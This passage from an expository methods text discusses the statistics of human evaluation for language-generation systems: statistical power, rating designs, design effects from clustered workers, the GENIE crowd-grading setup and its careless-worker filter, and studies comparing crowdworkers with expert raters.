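Most published human evaluations are much smaller than GENIE's. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card and colleagues (2020) collected 117 rating-scale comparisons from 41 papers at a leading 2019 conference on language processing. Of the experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer and only 18% used more than 200. To estimate the power of such experiments, they fitted a statistical model to several large sets of ratings to measure how much workers and items vary, then simulated new experiments with that much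 variation. The most common design had three workers and 100 items. Under the higher of their two variance settings, which was typical of the data, this design reached 80% power only if one system was better by at least 0.2 (20 points) on a scale from 0 to 1. Even under the lower setting, detecting a five-point difference with 100 items required at least ten ratings per item.

Low power hides real differences and distorts the ones that are detected. Suppose one system is truly two points better and an evaluator grades 100 answers from each. The standard error of the difference is 4.4 points, so an observed gap must be at least 8.6 points to count as significant. About 7% of such experiments would produce a gap that large. All of these would overstate the size of the true difference more than fourfold, and in about one in ten the wrong system would appear better. If only significant results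 are published, readers see mostly exaggerated differences.

Researchers could spot some of this by reporting uncertainty, but few do. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices for generated text, only 23% of papers in the field tested human ratings for significance. The survey also cites evidence that turning ordered categories into evenly spaced numbers, as GENIE does, further reduces statistical power. Neighbouring work still often omits error bars. Arawjo cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

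### One rating per answer or several

An evaluator who can afford 800 ratings could have 800 answers rated once or about 267 answers rated three times. Rating each answer once is usually the better way to estimate a system's average score, although repeated ratings let a second and third worker outvote a careless first one.

A rating can depart from the system's average because the answer is better or worse than usual, which contributes a variance of σ²<sub>answer</sub>, or because the rater is generous, strict or inattentive, which contributes σ²<sub>rater</sub>. With *B* ratings in total and *k* per answer, the evaluator covers *B*/*k* answers, and the variance of the mean is

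$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{B/k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{B} = \frac{k\,\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{B}$$

The rater's part of the variance depends only on the total number of ratings, not on how the evaluator spreads them across answers. The answer's part grows with *k*, so the total variance is smallest at *k* = 1. This is because rating a new answer averages out both kinds of variation, while rating an old one again averages out only the rater's.

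Suppose that answers and raters contribute equally to GENIE's σ of 0.31. With one rating per answer, 800 ratings give an interval of ±2.1 points. With three ratings per answer, the same 800 ratings give ±3.0, and narrowing the interval to ±2.1 would take 1,600. An evaluator who collected three ratings per answer but treated all 800 as independent would wrongly report ±2.1. Averaging the three ratings of each answer first, and counting 267 observations, gives the correct interval.

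Experimental results match the formula. Khashabi and colleagues found that rating each item once gave steadier results on ARC-DA, and *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reports the same for translation. In the translation study, professional translators marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 systems. The researchers simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a repeat study would preserve every significant difference the first had found. Rating *n* documents once was consistently more stable than rating half as many twice.

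The formula assumes that new answers are available and cost no more to rate than old ones. Once workers have rated every answer in a small test set, only repeated ratings can reduce the error further. Repeated ratings are also needed to find out which answers are bad, or how much workers disagree.

Sometimes the aim is to measure disagreement itself. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible. This is consistent with the formula, because the result concerns measures that depend on the spread of responses. One rating per comment, for example, can't show how sharply people divide over whether the comment is offensive. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026)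 found that the best designs used 40 to 100 ratings per conversation for measures that compare whole distributions of opinion about chatbot conversations. For plain accuracy on a set of social media comments, one rating per comment was best. GENIE's human score is an average, so one rating per item suits it.

### Workers who rate many answers

With one rating per answer, the 800 ratings could still come from only a few people. If a lenient worker rates 100 answers, those ratings are all too high together, and the leniency doesn't average out as it would across 100 different workers. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, which goes back to Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965. If each worker gives *m* ratings, and two ratings by the same worker have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of

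$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The interval widens by the square root of this factor. In the large sets of ratings that Card and colleagues fitted, workers' habits often differed with a standard deviation of around 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. Against a total standard deviation of 0.31, that makes ρ about 0.1² / 0.31², or roughly 0.1. This looks negligible but isn't:

| Workers | Ratings by each | Design effect | 95% interval for 800 ratings |
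|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 1.0 | ±2.1 |
| 80 | 10 | 1.9 | ±3.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 2.9 | ±3.7 |
| 8 | 100 | 10.9 | ±7.1 |

With 40 workers, an evaluator who ignored the clustering would report ±2.1, and intervals built this way would contain the true value only 75% of the time.

GENIE's bootstrap resamples single ratings, so its intervals leave this out. In the translation evaluation, 88 workers graded the 24 contest systems and several others. If they had shared the work equally, each would have rated about nine answers per system. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect would be 1.8, and the published intervals of ±2.0 should have been about ±2.7. The value of ρ is a guess, and equal workloads are a generous assumption. Amazon Mechanical Turk doesn't limit by default how much of a job one person can take, and Khashabi and colleagues had seen a few careless workers complete up to half of the tasks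 in earlier trials. Unequal workloads give the busiest workers more influence over the score. If one person gave 400 of the 800 ratings and 40 others gave ten each, the design effect with the same ρ would be about 21 and the interval would be almost ±10.

Clustering also explains why Card and colleagues recommend more than one worker per item, although the formula for repeated ratings favours only one. In their simulations, every worker rates every item, so three ratings per item means three workers in the whole experiment. Under their high-variance setting, workers differ with a standard deviation of 0.11 in how much they favour one system over another. With three workers, this variation alone gives the comparison a standard error of about six points, which adding items cannot reduce. Adding workers can reduce it, even without repeated ratings, if each answer goes to a different worker.

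In the simulations by Pandita and colleagues, ignoring who gave which rating made experiments look much more powerful than they were. The social media comments came in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. Telling a slightly corrupted set of responses from an intact one by accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation drew raters separately for each comment, but 2,500 when it drew whole batches with their raters.

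The evaluator can resample whole workers instead of single ratings, so that the bootstrap intervals reflect differences between people. This works badly with few workers, as a study of clustered questions shows. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, scored a language model on sets of 100 maths problems, made by filling templates with different names and numbers. When the problems came from ten templates, resampling whole templates gave intervals with only 85% coverage. Estimating ρ beforehand from other problems and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect raised coverage to at least 93%. GENIE kept a history of each worker's ratings, so it could have estimated ρ for workers in a similar way.

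An evaluator comparing systems can cancel much of the variation between raters by having the same person rate every system's answer to a given question, so that a strict rater lowers all the scores alike. In Riley and colleagues' English-to-German data, this roughly doubled the stability of the ranking compared with assigning answers freely. They also suggest rescaling each rater's scores to a common average and spread, which helped most in studies that had not grouped answers this way. Neither remedy suits GENIE well, because systems arrive months apart, when different raters may be available, and rescaling every rater to the same average discards the absolute level that GENIE was built to report.

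### Small samples

GENIE's samples are large enough for the normal approximation. Many evaluations have samples that are too small for it, either because experts write and grade a few dozen difficult questions or because evaluators split a larger test by topic. An evaluator who uses a small set of human ratings to correct automatic scores has the same problem.

The formula fails most clearly when every answer gets the same rating. If workers choose "strongly agree" for all 20 answers, the observed σ is zero and the formula gives 100% ± 0. The bootstrap gives the same result, because every resample of 20 perfect ratings contains only perfect ratings. For answers marked only as right or wrong, the Wilson interval avoids this problem by including the true success rates that could plausibly have produced the observed result. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

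Bowyer and colleagues measured how often different intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew true accuracies at random and simulated tests of 3 to 100 right-or-wrong questions. With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap interval also fell short of 95%. Both did worse with fewer questions. Wilson intervals came close to 95%, as did Bayesian intervals that started by treating all accuracies as equally likely. When the questions came in related groups, the usual correction for clustering also failed in small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage.

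Wilson intervals do not apply to a five-level scale. Arawjo simulated samples of 15 to 100 scores, including five-level ratings, and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every case. Arawjo advises against them for fewer than 100 items. The smooth bootstrap, a variant, reached 95% coverage on five-level ratings, but its intervals became wider than necessary as samples grew. For the average of five-level ratings, Arawjo recommends an interval calculated on a log-odds scale and converted back, which cannot extend below 0% or above 100%. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

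These corrections are worth making because they take almost no effort, but at 100 answers they are smaller than the correction for clustering. An interval with 92.5% coverage is about 9% too narrow, while one that ignores a design effect of 2.9 is 41% too narrow.

### Unrepresentative questions and shared bias

Questions can also cluster. In Qiu's experiment, scores on sets of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten versions of ten templates. The ordinary interval stayed about as wide, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The model tended to get all versions of a problem right or all of them wrong (ρ = 0.74), so extra versions added little information. ARC-DA's exam questions are more varied, so the effect there is probably much smaller.

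Koehn saw the same problem in translation. When he took blocks of 300 consecutive sentences from parliamentary debates, one system's BLEU score ranged from 21 to 37, because neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic and a speaker's style. When he took every hundredth sentence instead, the scores ranged only from 27 to 31. A bootstrap of one consecutive block resamples the same few topics, so it can't show how the system would score on other topics.

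An interval also applies only to questions like the ones in the sample. ARC-DA consists of questions that people tend to answer in similar words, so its intervals don't extend to science questions with more varied answers. But a reader who cares only about ARC-DA's own 1,397 test questions can be more confident than GENIE's intervals suggest. GENIE's raters graded 800 of them, and the bootstrap treats those 800 as a sample from an unlimited supply of questions. Only 597 are ungraded, so the sampling error is smaller than the bootstrap estimates, though the variation between raters remains.

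Intervals of this kind leave out errors that all the raters share. If a perfect set of ARC-DA answers would score only about 90% on GENIE, as Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues estimated, the interval around 80.8 is centred too low. Resampling the ratings doesn't reveal this bias, because every resample contains the same mistakes in roughly the same proportion. Grading 80,000 answers instead of 800 would shrink the interval from ±2.1 to ±0.2 but barely move its centre, so the true mark would be even more likely to fall outside it. An interval around F1 or any other automatic metric also leaves out the metric's consistent errors.

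## Experiments on rating scales, repeated ratings and careless workers

Before computing a score from ratings, an evaluator has to choose a scale, decide how many workers rate each answer, and find workers who read the answers they rate. While designing GENIE, Khashabi and colleagues ran an experiment to test the choice of scale and the number of workers per answer. They also hid test questions among the tasks and built a statistical model to spot careless workers.

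### GENIE's design experiment

The experiment used the full-sized T5's answers to 360 ARC-DA development questions. Three crowdworkers rated each answer on the five-level agreement scale. In a separate run, three workers rated each answer on a two-level scale, with ratings scored as 0 or 1. Khashabi and colleagues ran both versions on each of three weekdays, for a total of 6,480 ratings.

Khashabi and colleagues combined the three ratings of each answer by taking the mean and, separately, by majority vote. To compare single with repeated ratings, they simulated smaller studies from the same data. A repeated-rating study kept all three ratings for a random third of the answers, while a single-rating study kept one rating for every answer. Both used 360 ratings, so they would have cost the same. The team ran 500 rounds of resampling and measured how much the scores varied.

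Scores were fairly stable across the three days with every combination of scale and method of combining ratings, and slightly steadier with five levels and a mean. Collecting one rating per answer reduced the variation most on every scale. GENIE therefore adopted a five-level scale, one rating per answer and the mean.

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer five levels, since ratings of only 0 and 1 have the largest possible spread for a given mean. For a system that scores 80%, a two-level scale would need about two-thirds more ratings to give an equally narrow confidence interval. Majority voting has no effect when each answer has only one rating.

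The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of single ratings. As Khashabi and colleagues describe it, every single-rating round included all 360 questions, while each repeated-rating round drew 120, so only the repeated-rating scores varied with the chance of drawing easy or hard questions. If answers and raters contribute equally to the variation, repeated ratings should make the standard deviation 1.4 times as large as with single ratings, but this design would make it look twice as large.

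Single ratings are still better without this advantage. They give a lower variance under the variance formula, and Riley and colleagues also found them better with professional translators. But GENIE's experiment covered one model and one task with very short answers. Workers may disagree more about a long summary, and an evaluator gains less from spreading ratings over more answers when more of the variation comes from the raters.

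A score can be stable across repeated evaluations and still be wrong. An expert who knew the task well scored T5's answers at 80.3%, about 14 points above T5's human score on the test set. The two scores cover different questions, but the difference is still larger than the gap between expert and crowd scores for the UnifiedQA systems. Repeating an evaluation on three weekdays won't reveal that workers are too harsh if they are equally harsh each day.

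### What a single rating gives up

With only one rating per answer, an evaluator can't measure how much raters agree. A rating of 0.25 could come from a poor answer, a strict worker or a mistake, and there is no second rating to compare it with. The evaluator could collect two extra ratings for each answer in a small subset. For 50 answers, this adds 100 ratings to GENIE's usual 800 and gives at least a rough measure of agreement.

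Some evaluations need far more than three ratings per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, fitted a simulator to datasets in which several people had labelled each item. They then compared a model that reproduced the human labels with a slightly corrupted copy, using 2,500 ratings in total. With label patterns from a set of social media comments, the better model came out ahead this often:

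| Ratings per comment | Comments | Judged by majority label | Judged by spread of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

The third column gives results for accuracy, which is how often a model's most common label matches the human one. Extra ratings per comment hurt this measure because they leave fewer comments, and with only ten comments the two models often tie. The last column compares the full distribution of labels, such as a 60–40 split over whether a comment is toxic. Here, many ratings per comment make up for having fewer comments.

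Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise this research for a general audience and warn that one, three or five raters per item are often too few. Their warning mainly concerns tasks where the range of opinion matters. It applies little to ARC-DA, because if two people disagree about, for example, whether water freezing is a change of state, one of them is wrong.

Khashabi and colleagues cite earlier research in favour of single ratings, but *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* points out that this research concerned labels for training models. Their own experiment is therefore more relevant to evaluation, despite its small scope.

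### Recent experiments on scales and instructions

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared four ways of rating the same eight texts. The texts were the best and worst output from each of four language models that had answered a question about a page on a company intranet. One group of participants rated each text on a five-point scale, and another said whether it met each criterion. A third group chose the better of two texts, and a fourth picked the best and worst of four.

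GPT-4 ranked first overall under every method, but the order of the other models changed. A different group of only five people used each method, so the changes could easily be due to chance. The five-point scale was the quickest, at 26 minutes on average, compared with 33 for yes-or-no judgments and 61 for pairs. Popp and colleagues estimated that a study of the eight texts would need 13 participants with the five-point scale and more than 150 with any other method, but five people per method are far too few to establish a difference that large.

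The participants' complaints are more useful, because even a few people can show that a form is confusing. Two of the five who gave yes-or-no judgments wanted an option like "partly true". All five who used the five-point scale had to keep scrolling, because the text they were rating moved out of view. At first, many participants weren't sure whether to judge how faithfully an answer reproduced the source page or how well it answered the question. Nine of the 20 found it hard to say whether a text was "honest", and some couldn't separate "readability" from "fluency" even with written definitions.

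A supervisor sat with these participants and answered their questions, and some of them could not have finished without that help. Crowdworkers have no supervisor present, so if the instructions are ambiguous, each worker interprets them alone, and the evaluator sees only noisier ratings or a shift in the average. GENIE's qualification test could identify a worker who had badly misread the task, but not workers who interpreted "satisfactory" in different, reasonable ways.

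*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a larger experiment on numeric scales. Twelve graduate students rated 150 items from several benchmarks on each of three scales, in random order, and language models rated items on the same scales. Human and model ratings agreed best on the scale from 0 to 5. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment isolates the effect of the range of numbers and doesn't show whether five fixed levels are better than two or ten. Closer agreement with a model also doesn't mean that the human ratings are more accurate.

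### Why a few careless workers matter

In GENIE's early trials, a few careless workers did up to half of the tasks. They rated correctly at first and then switched to arbitrary ratings.

When each answer gets only one rating, other workers can't outvote a careless one. Suppose two systems deserve scores of 80% and 70%, but a worker who picks levels at random supplies half of the ratings for each. Random choices average 50%, so the scores fall to 65% and 60%, halving the gap. If that worker instead rates half of the better system's answers and none of the other's, the better system scores 65% and ranks below the other, which stays at 70%.

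Capping how many answers each worker may rate can limit the damage done by a careless one. Riley and colleagues tested equal workloads on their translation data and found that they made system rankings more stable for English to German but less stable for English to Chinese. The English to Chinese raters often disagreed about single documents but largely agreed on the overall order of the systems, so a study that relied heavily on a few of them still gave consistent rankings. Riley and colleagues recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training. Their raters were all professionals, and the case for a cap is stronger when any worker might be rating at random.

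Pandita and colleagues note in their 2026 study of rater behaviour that public datasets often omit the identifiers that show which ratings came from the same person, so outsiders can rarely check whether a published score depends on a few raters.

### Test questions

GENIE hides known good and known bad answers among the tasks. The good ones are gold answers, and the bad ones are gold answers shifted along the list so that each lands on another question. For example, "Water freezing is an example of what?" might appear with the answer "gravity", which looks plausible at a glance because it has the length and vocabulary of a real answer. Both kinds are necessary because a worker who always chooses "strongly agree" would pass a test with only good answers, and one who always chooses "strongly disagree" would pass a test with only bad ones.

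These tests consider only the side of the scale a worker chooses, so "agree" and "strongly agree" both count as accepting an answer. The tests can therefore detect workers who don't read, but not workers who know little science or grade too strictly. A worker who rejects "gravity" for the freezing question might still accept "solid changing to a liquid".

A worker who rates perfect answers "agree" instead of "strongly agree" passes every test but scores each answer 25 points too low. If two in five workers did this, their mild strictness alone would produce the 90% ceiling that Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues estimated for GENIE, and no filter based on these tests would remove it.

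The tests also use up ratings. If 80 of a system's 800 tasks are tests, 720 real ratings remain and the confidence interval is about 5% wider. The tests are still worth including, because one careless worker might do half the ratings.

### A model of each worker's accuracy

Many methods for finding careless workers look for people who disagree with everyone else, but these don't work for GENIE because its workers rate different answers. Khashabi and colleagues tried clustering methods that need no test questions, but they performed poorly. The team therefore modelled workers' results on test questions, treating gold answers and wrong answers separately and marking a worker as careless if the results on either kind were bad enough.

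Suppose a worker takes *n* tests of one kind and gets *X* right. The model has three layers:

$$Z \sim \text{Categorical}(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k), \qquad P \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_Z,\beta_Z), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n,P)$$

*Z* is the worker's group, such as careful or careless, and θ gives the share of workers in each group. *P* is the worker's accuracy, which varies within a group according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. The group's mean accuracy is α/(α+β), and a larger α+β means that its members' accuracies are more alike. The worker gets each test right with probability *P*, independently of the other tests.

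In one version, Khashabi and colleagues fixed the groups in advance. Careless workers make up 5% and follow Beta(0.5, 4.5), with a mean accuracy of 10%. Careful workers make up 95% and follow Beta(9.5, 0.5), with a mean of 95%. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a worker with *x* correct answers is careless:

$$\Pr(\text{careless}\mid x)=\frac{0.05\,L_{\text{careless}}}{0.05\,L_{\text{careless}}+0.95\,L_{\text{careful}}}, \qquad L=\frac{B(x+\alpha,\;n-x+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

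*L* measures how well a group explains the result, and *B* is the beta function. For a worker who gets all six tests wrong, *L* reduces to a product of six fractions. The first is the group's average error rate, and each later one is the error rate to expect after the mistakes so far:

$$L_{\text{careless}}=\tfrac{4.5}{5}\cdot\tfrac{5.5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{6.5}{7}\cdot\tfrac{7.5}{8}\cdot\tfrac{8.5}{9}\cdot\tfrac{9.5}{10}\approx 0.644$$

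$$L_{\text{careful}}=\tfrac{0.5}{10}\cdot\tfrac{1.5}{11}\cdot\tfrac{2.5}{12}\cdot\tfrac{3.5}{13}\cdot\tfrac{4.5}{14}\cdot\tfrac{5.5}{15}\approx 0.000045$$

Weighting these by 0.05 and 0.95 gives 0.0322 and 0.00004, so the worker is careless with a probability of 99.9%. The same calculation for other results gives:

| Correct out of 6 | Probability of being careless |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 96% |
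| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.2% |
| 6 | less than 0.01% |

The model marks a worker as careless only when the probability of carelessness is above 99%, so a worker with one correct answer out of six stays until there is more evidence. The threshold is strict because removal is permanent. A worker removed by mistake loses the income and can't take more tests to correct the error.

The fixed version works poorly for workers who get half of the tests right. After 20 tests, it gives such a worker only a 30% probability of being careless, and more tests never raise that above 53%. Neither group includes many people with an accuracy near 50%, so the result fits both badly. In their early trials, Khashabi and colleagues had seen workers start carefully and then click at random, which could produce a result like this. The model counts correct answers but ignores their order, so it can't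 detect when a worker stops reading.

GENIE's live system uses a version that learns the groups from the data with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess about the groups and calculates how likely each worker is to belong to each one. It then adjusts the group sizes and beta distributions to fit the workers assigned to them, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Real data contain few careless workers, so Khashabi and colleagues stabilised the estimates by adding 40 imaginary workers with 20 tests each. Of these, 36 had 19 correct answers and the other four had 1, 1, 5 and 10. Because one of the imaginary careless workers got half of the tests right, the learned version is probably better at catching careless workers with similar scores.

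### How well the filter works

Khashabi and colleagues tested the filter on 25 simulated rounds of grading, with realistic numbers of tests per worker. Between 1% and 10% of the simulated workers were careless. In each round, the careless workers' average accuracy was somewhere between 0% and 50%, and the other workers' was between 95% and 100%. Precision is the share of flagged workers who really were careless, and recall is the share of careless workers whom the filter flagged. The table gives precision first, then recall:

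| Version of the model | 1–4 tests | 5–14 tests | 15 or more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned groups (used by GENIE) | 100% / 15% | 100% / 77% | 100% / 100% |
| Fixed groups (worked example) | 100% / 24% | 100% / 91% | 100% / 87% |
| All accuracies equally likely at first | 56% / 86% | 93% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The last version flags anyone whose accuracy is almost certainly below 90%. It uses no prior assumption about workers, so one wrong answer on a worker's only test is enough for 99% certainty. Nearly half of the people it flagged after one to four tests were careful workers who had made a mistake. The other two versions assume that most workers are careful, so they require more evidence to flag someone.

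Waiting also lets careless ratings accumulate. With 5% of tasks as tests of each kind, a worker typically rates 100 answers before seeing five tests with wrong answers. If someone rated 100 of a system's 800 answers at random, a true score of 80% would fall to about 76%, a larger error than the usual confidence interval allows for. GENIE keeps each worker's history across submissions, so it should eventually catch a careless worker who returns often, but it could easily miss one who rates a single system and leaves.

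The two groups of workers were also easier to tell apart in the simulation than they would be in real life. Almost no simulated worker had an accuracy between about 50% and 95%, and nobody's accuracy changed during the job, as it would if workers got tired or distracted.

In the real trial, workers graded German-to-English systems from the 2021 WMT translation contest. Khashabi and colleagues reviewed the test results by hand and removed 5 of the 88 workers (5.7%). If the workers had shared the systems equally, each would have taken about 11 tests of each kind, enough to identify most careless workers. The researchers split the data by date to test the model on the later part, but found only two careless workers there. That was too few to measure precision or recall, so the evidence for the automatic filter comes from the simulation.

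### Screening workers before the job

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried to find good workers before the real grading began. They admitted 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. After some training, each worker judged three article summaries on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether everything in the summary appeared in the article. The researchers compared these judgments with their own. As a check, they also hid an instruction in the last article telling workers to ignore the task and select particular answers.

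Of the 200 workers, 62 failed the hidden check. A high approval rate, which GENIE also relies on, evidently doesn't guarantee that a worker will read the text.

Only 26 workers made at most one mistake on the summaries. The researchers then invited them to rate 40 more, which took about an hour, and 12 finished. The search cost $514, or about $43 for each of those 12 workers.

Eight of the 12 workers then completed a new task, rating on a five-point scale how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.534 among the screened workers and 0.080 among 276 workers who had met only the basic requirements.

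Filtering the unscreened workers afterwards was less effective. Removing those who worked too fast or did too few tasks barely changed agreement among the rest. MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability from the pattern of agreement, raised alpha to 0.380 but kept only 19% of the workers. A stricter setting raised alpha to 0.754 but left 12 of the 30 tasks with no ratings.

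The screened workers agreed closely with one another, but the study did not show that their scores were accurate. On a sample of 50 ratings, those scores had a correlation of 0.03 with expert judgments, far below the agreement among workers. The 95% interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which Zhang and colleagues rightly said was too wide for any conclusion. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the same judgments, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96, so the experts were at least consistent enough for another grader to match.

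Workers can agree closely and still be wrong if they take the same shortcut, such as looking for shared words instead of shared information. Screening for agreement would keep all of them. For accurate ratings, an evaluator has to compare workers with a trusted standard on the task they will do, using enough examples to give a narrow confidence interval.

One of the 12 also seems to have been careless. This worker made only one mistake in the first test, but then submitted most of the hour-long task faster than a person reading 130 words a minute could have finished the articles. That is a slow pace for silent reading, so the speed alone is weak evidence of carelessness, but the worker's ratings also differed from everyone else's. Removing those ratings raised the group's alpha on that task from 0.396 to 0.454. Workers who pass an entry test may still be careless later, so an evaluator who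 screens them beforehand still needs hidden test questions during the job.

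## Experiments that compare crowdworkers with expert graders

Researchers give the same texts to crowdworkers and experts and compare the scores to find out whether careful workers judge answers as well as people with relevant training. Hidden test questions can't measure this. On ARC-DA, the crowd and the one expert mostly agreed about which systems were best. With longer texts, crowdworkers and experts can disagree about whether a system is good.

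### Stories rated by workers and teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk workers to evaluate stories, puns, paraphrases and other open-ended text. The most common design used a five-point scale, three workers per item and 100 items. Few papers gave enough detail to repeat the work. Worker qualifications were not mentioned in 32 papers, and 14 did not give the number of raters. All the text was in English, but only 11 papers mentioned a language test or a restriction to English-speaking countries.

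The team then tested the usual design. They took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a human story cut to at most 150 words, and had GPT-2 write a story for each prompt. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The workers lived in mainly English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. Three English teachers used the same form to rate the human stories and, a week later, the GPT-2 stories, without being told that a machine had written the second set.

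| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, day 1 | Human | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, day 2 | Human | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, day 3 | Human | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
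| Teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Many of GPT-2's stories soon strayed from the prompt, and the teachers scored them 1.28 points lower for relevance than the human stories. Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories gave them 3.44, almost the same as the 3.46 that another group gave the human stories on day 3. Neither the teachers nor the workers found much difference in grammar, which GPT-2 usually got right.

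Workers graded far better when they saw the human story and GPT-2's story for the same prompt side by side. The gaps between their scores for the two stories on coherence, relevance and likability were then about two-thirds as large as the teachers' gaps. Much of the original problem was therefore calibration, since people who see only weak stories tend to mark them generously.

The teachers also had more chance to calibrate their ratings, an advantage unrelated to their training. The same three teachers rated both sets of stories, while Karpinska and colleagues recruited new workers for each experiment. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, and most workers rated only one or two. Still, three other teachers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, also rated the human stories higher on everything except grammar, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual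 panel.

Many workers also barely read the stories. Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between a worker's submissions, because Mechanical Turk's timer overstates working time when people accept several tasks at once and do them in turn. On average, 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time was below 40 seconds per story, and a much stricter approval rule hardly helped. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human-written story and 87 on one by GPT-2, spending longer on the latter because they tried to work out what the stranger passages were meant to say.

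GENIE's workers also graded each system separately, but for translation they had a reference to compare with. The reference may have steadied their ratings, as the human stories did here.

### Telling human text from machine text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to read five passages each (stories, local news articles or recipes) and judge whether a person or a machine had written them. Workers rated each passage on a four-level scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". When the machine passages came from GPT-2, workers identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time. With the larger GPT-3, they were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. They were equally confident in both cases, choosing "definitely" for about half of the passages.

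The researchers then recruited new workers and gave them one of three kinds of short training before the GPT-3 task. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. A second group practised on three passages and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. The third group practised on three pairs, each with one human and one machine passage.

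| Training | Correct | Answered "definitely" | Called human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% | 63% |
| Examples | 55% | 65% | 56% |
| Pairs | 53% | 53% | 52% |

Only the examples produced a statistically significant improvement overall, and that improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The examples raised confidence by 15 percentage points but accuracy by only five, so most of the added confidence was unjustified.

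No experts took part, so the experiment can't show that experts would have done better. Some of the passages may have been indistinguishable. Guessing who wrote a text is also different from grading it, because a machine can write a recipe as good as a person's. The workers' explanations are more relevant to grading. In a sample of 150, untrained workers mentioned spelling, style and other matters of form about twice as often as content, although GPT-3's mistakes were mostly in the content. Among workers trained with examples, half of the reasons were about content. Graders who read for style will overrate any fluent model, including those of 2026.

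### Agreement and correctness

Researchers often report how closely raters agree as evidence that the ratings are good. But raters can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose each rating is the sum of three parts that vary independently: the answer's true quality, with variance *T*; an error that all raters share, such as a weakness for fluent prose, with variance *S*; and an error peculiar to one rater, with variance *E*. The correlation between two raters is then

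$$\frac{T+S}{T+S+E}$$

and the correlation between the average of *k* raters and the true quality is

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{T+S+E/k}}$$

Error that raters share raises their agreement but makes their scores less accurate. If the variance of true quality is *T* = 1, that of shared error is *S* = 3 and that of individual error is *E* = 1, two raters have a correlation of 0.8, which most researchers would consider good. Yet the average of a thousand raters would have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, because adding raters reduces only the individual error. With *T* = 1, *S* = 0 and *E* = 4, two raters have a correlation of only 0.2, but the average of 20 has a correlation of 0.91 with true quality. If everyone is too generous by the same amount on every answer, neither correlation changes, but the human score is still too high.

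Agreement among graders can reveal little about how well they tell human stories from generated ones. In Karpinska and colleagues' experiment, Krippendorff's alpha for the coherence of human stories was 0.14 among both the teachers and the day 1 workers, but only the teachers clearly separated these stories from GPT-2's when they saw each set alone. Alpha is also low when ratings vary little. It was 0.00 for the teachers' grammar ratings of GPT-2's stories, although all three teachers chose the same level for a quarter of them. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the highest alpha was 0.11, among workers who judged stories after reading the instructions, and those workers were right half the time.

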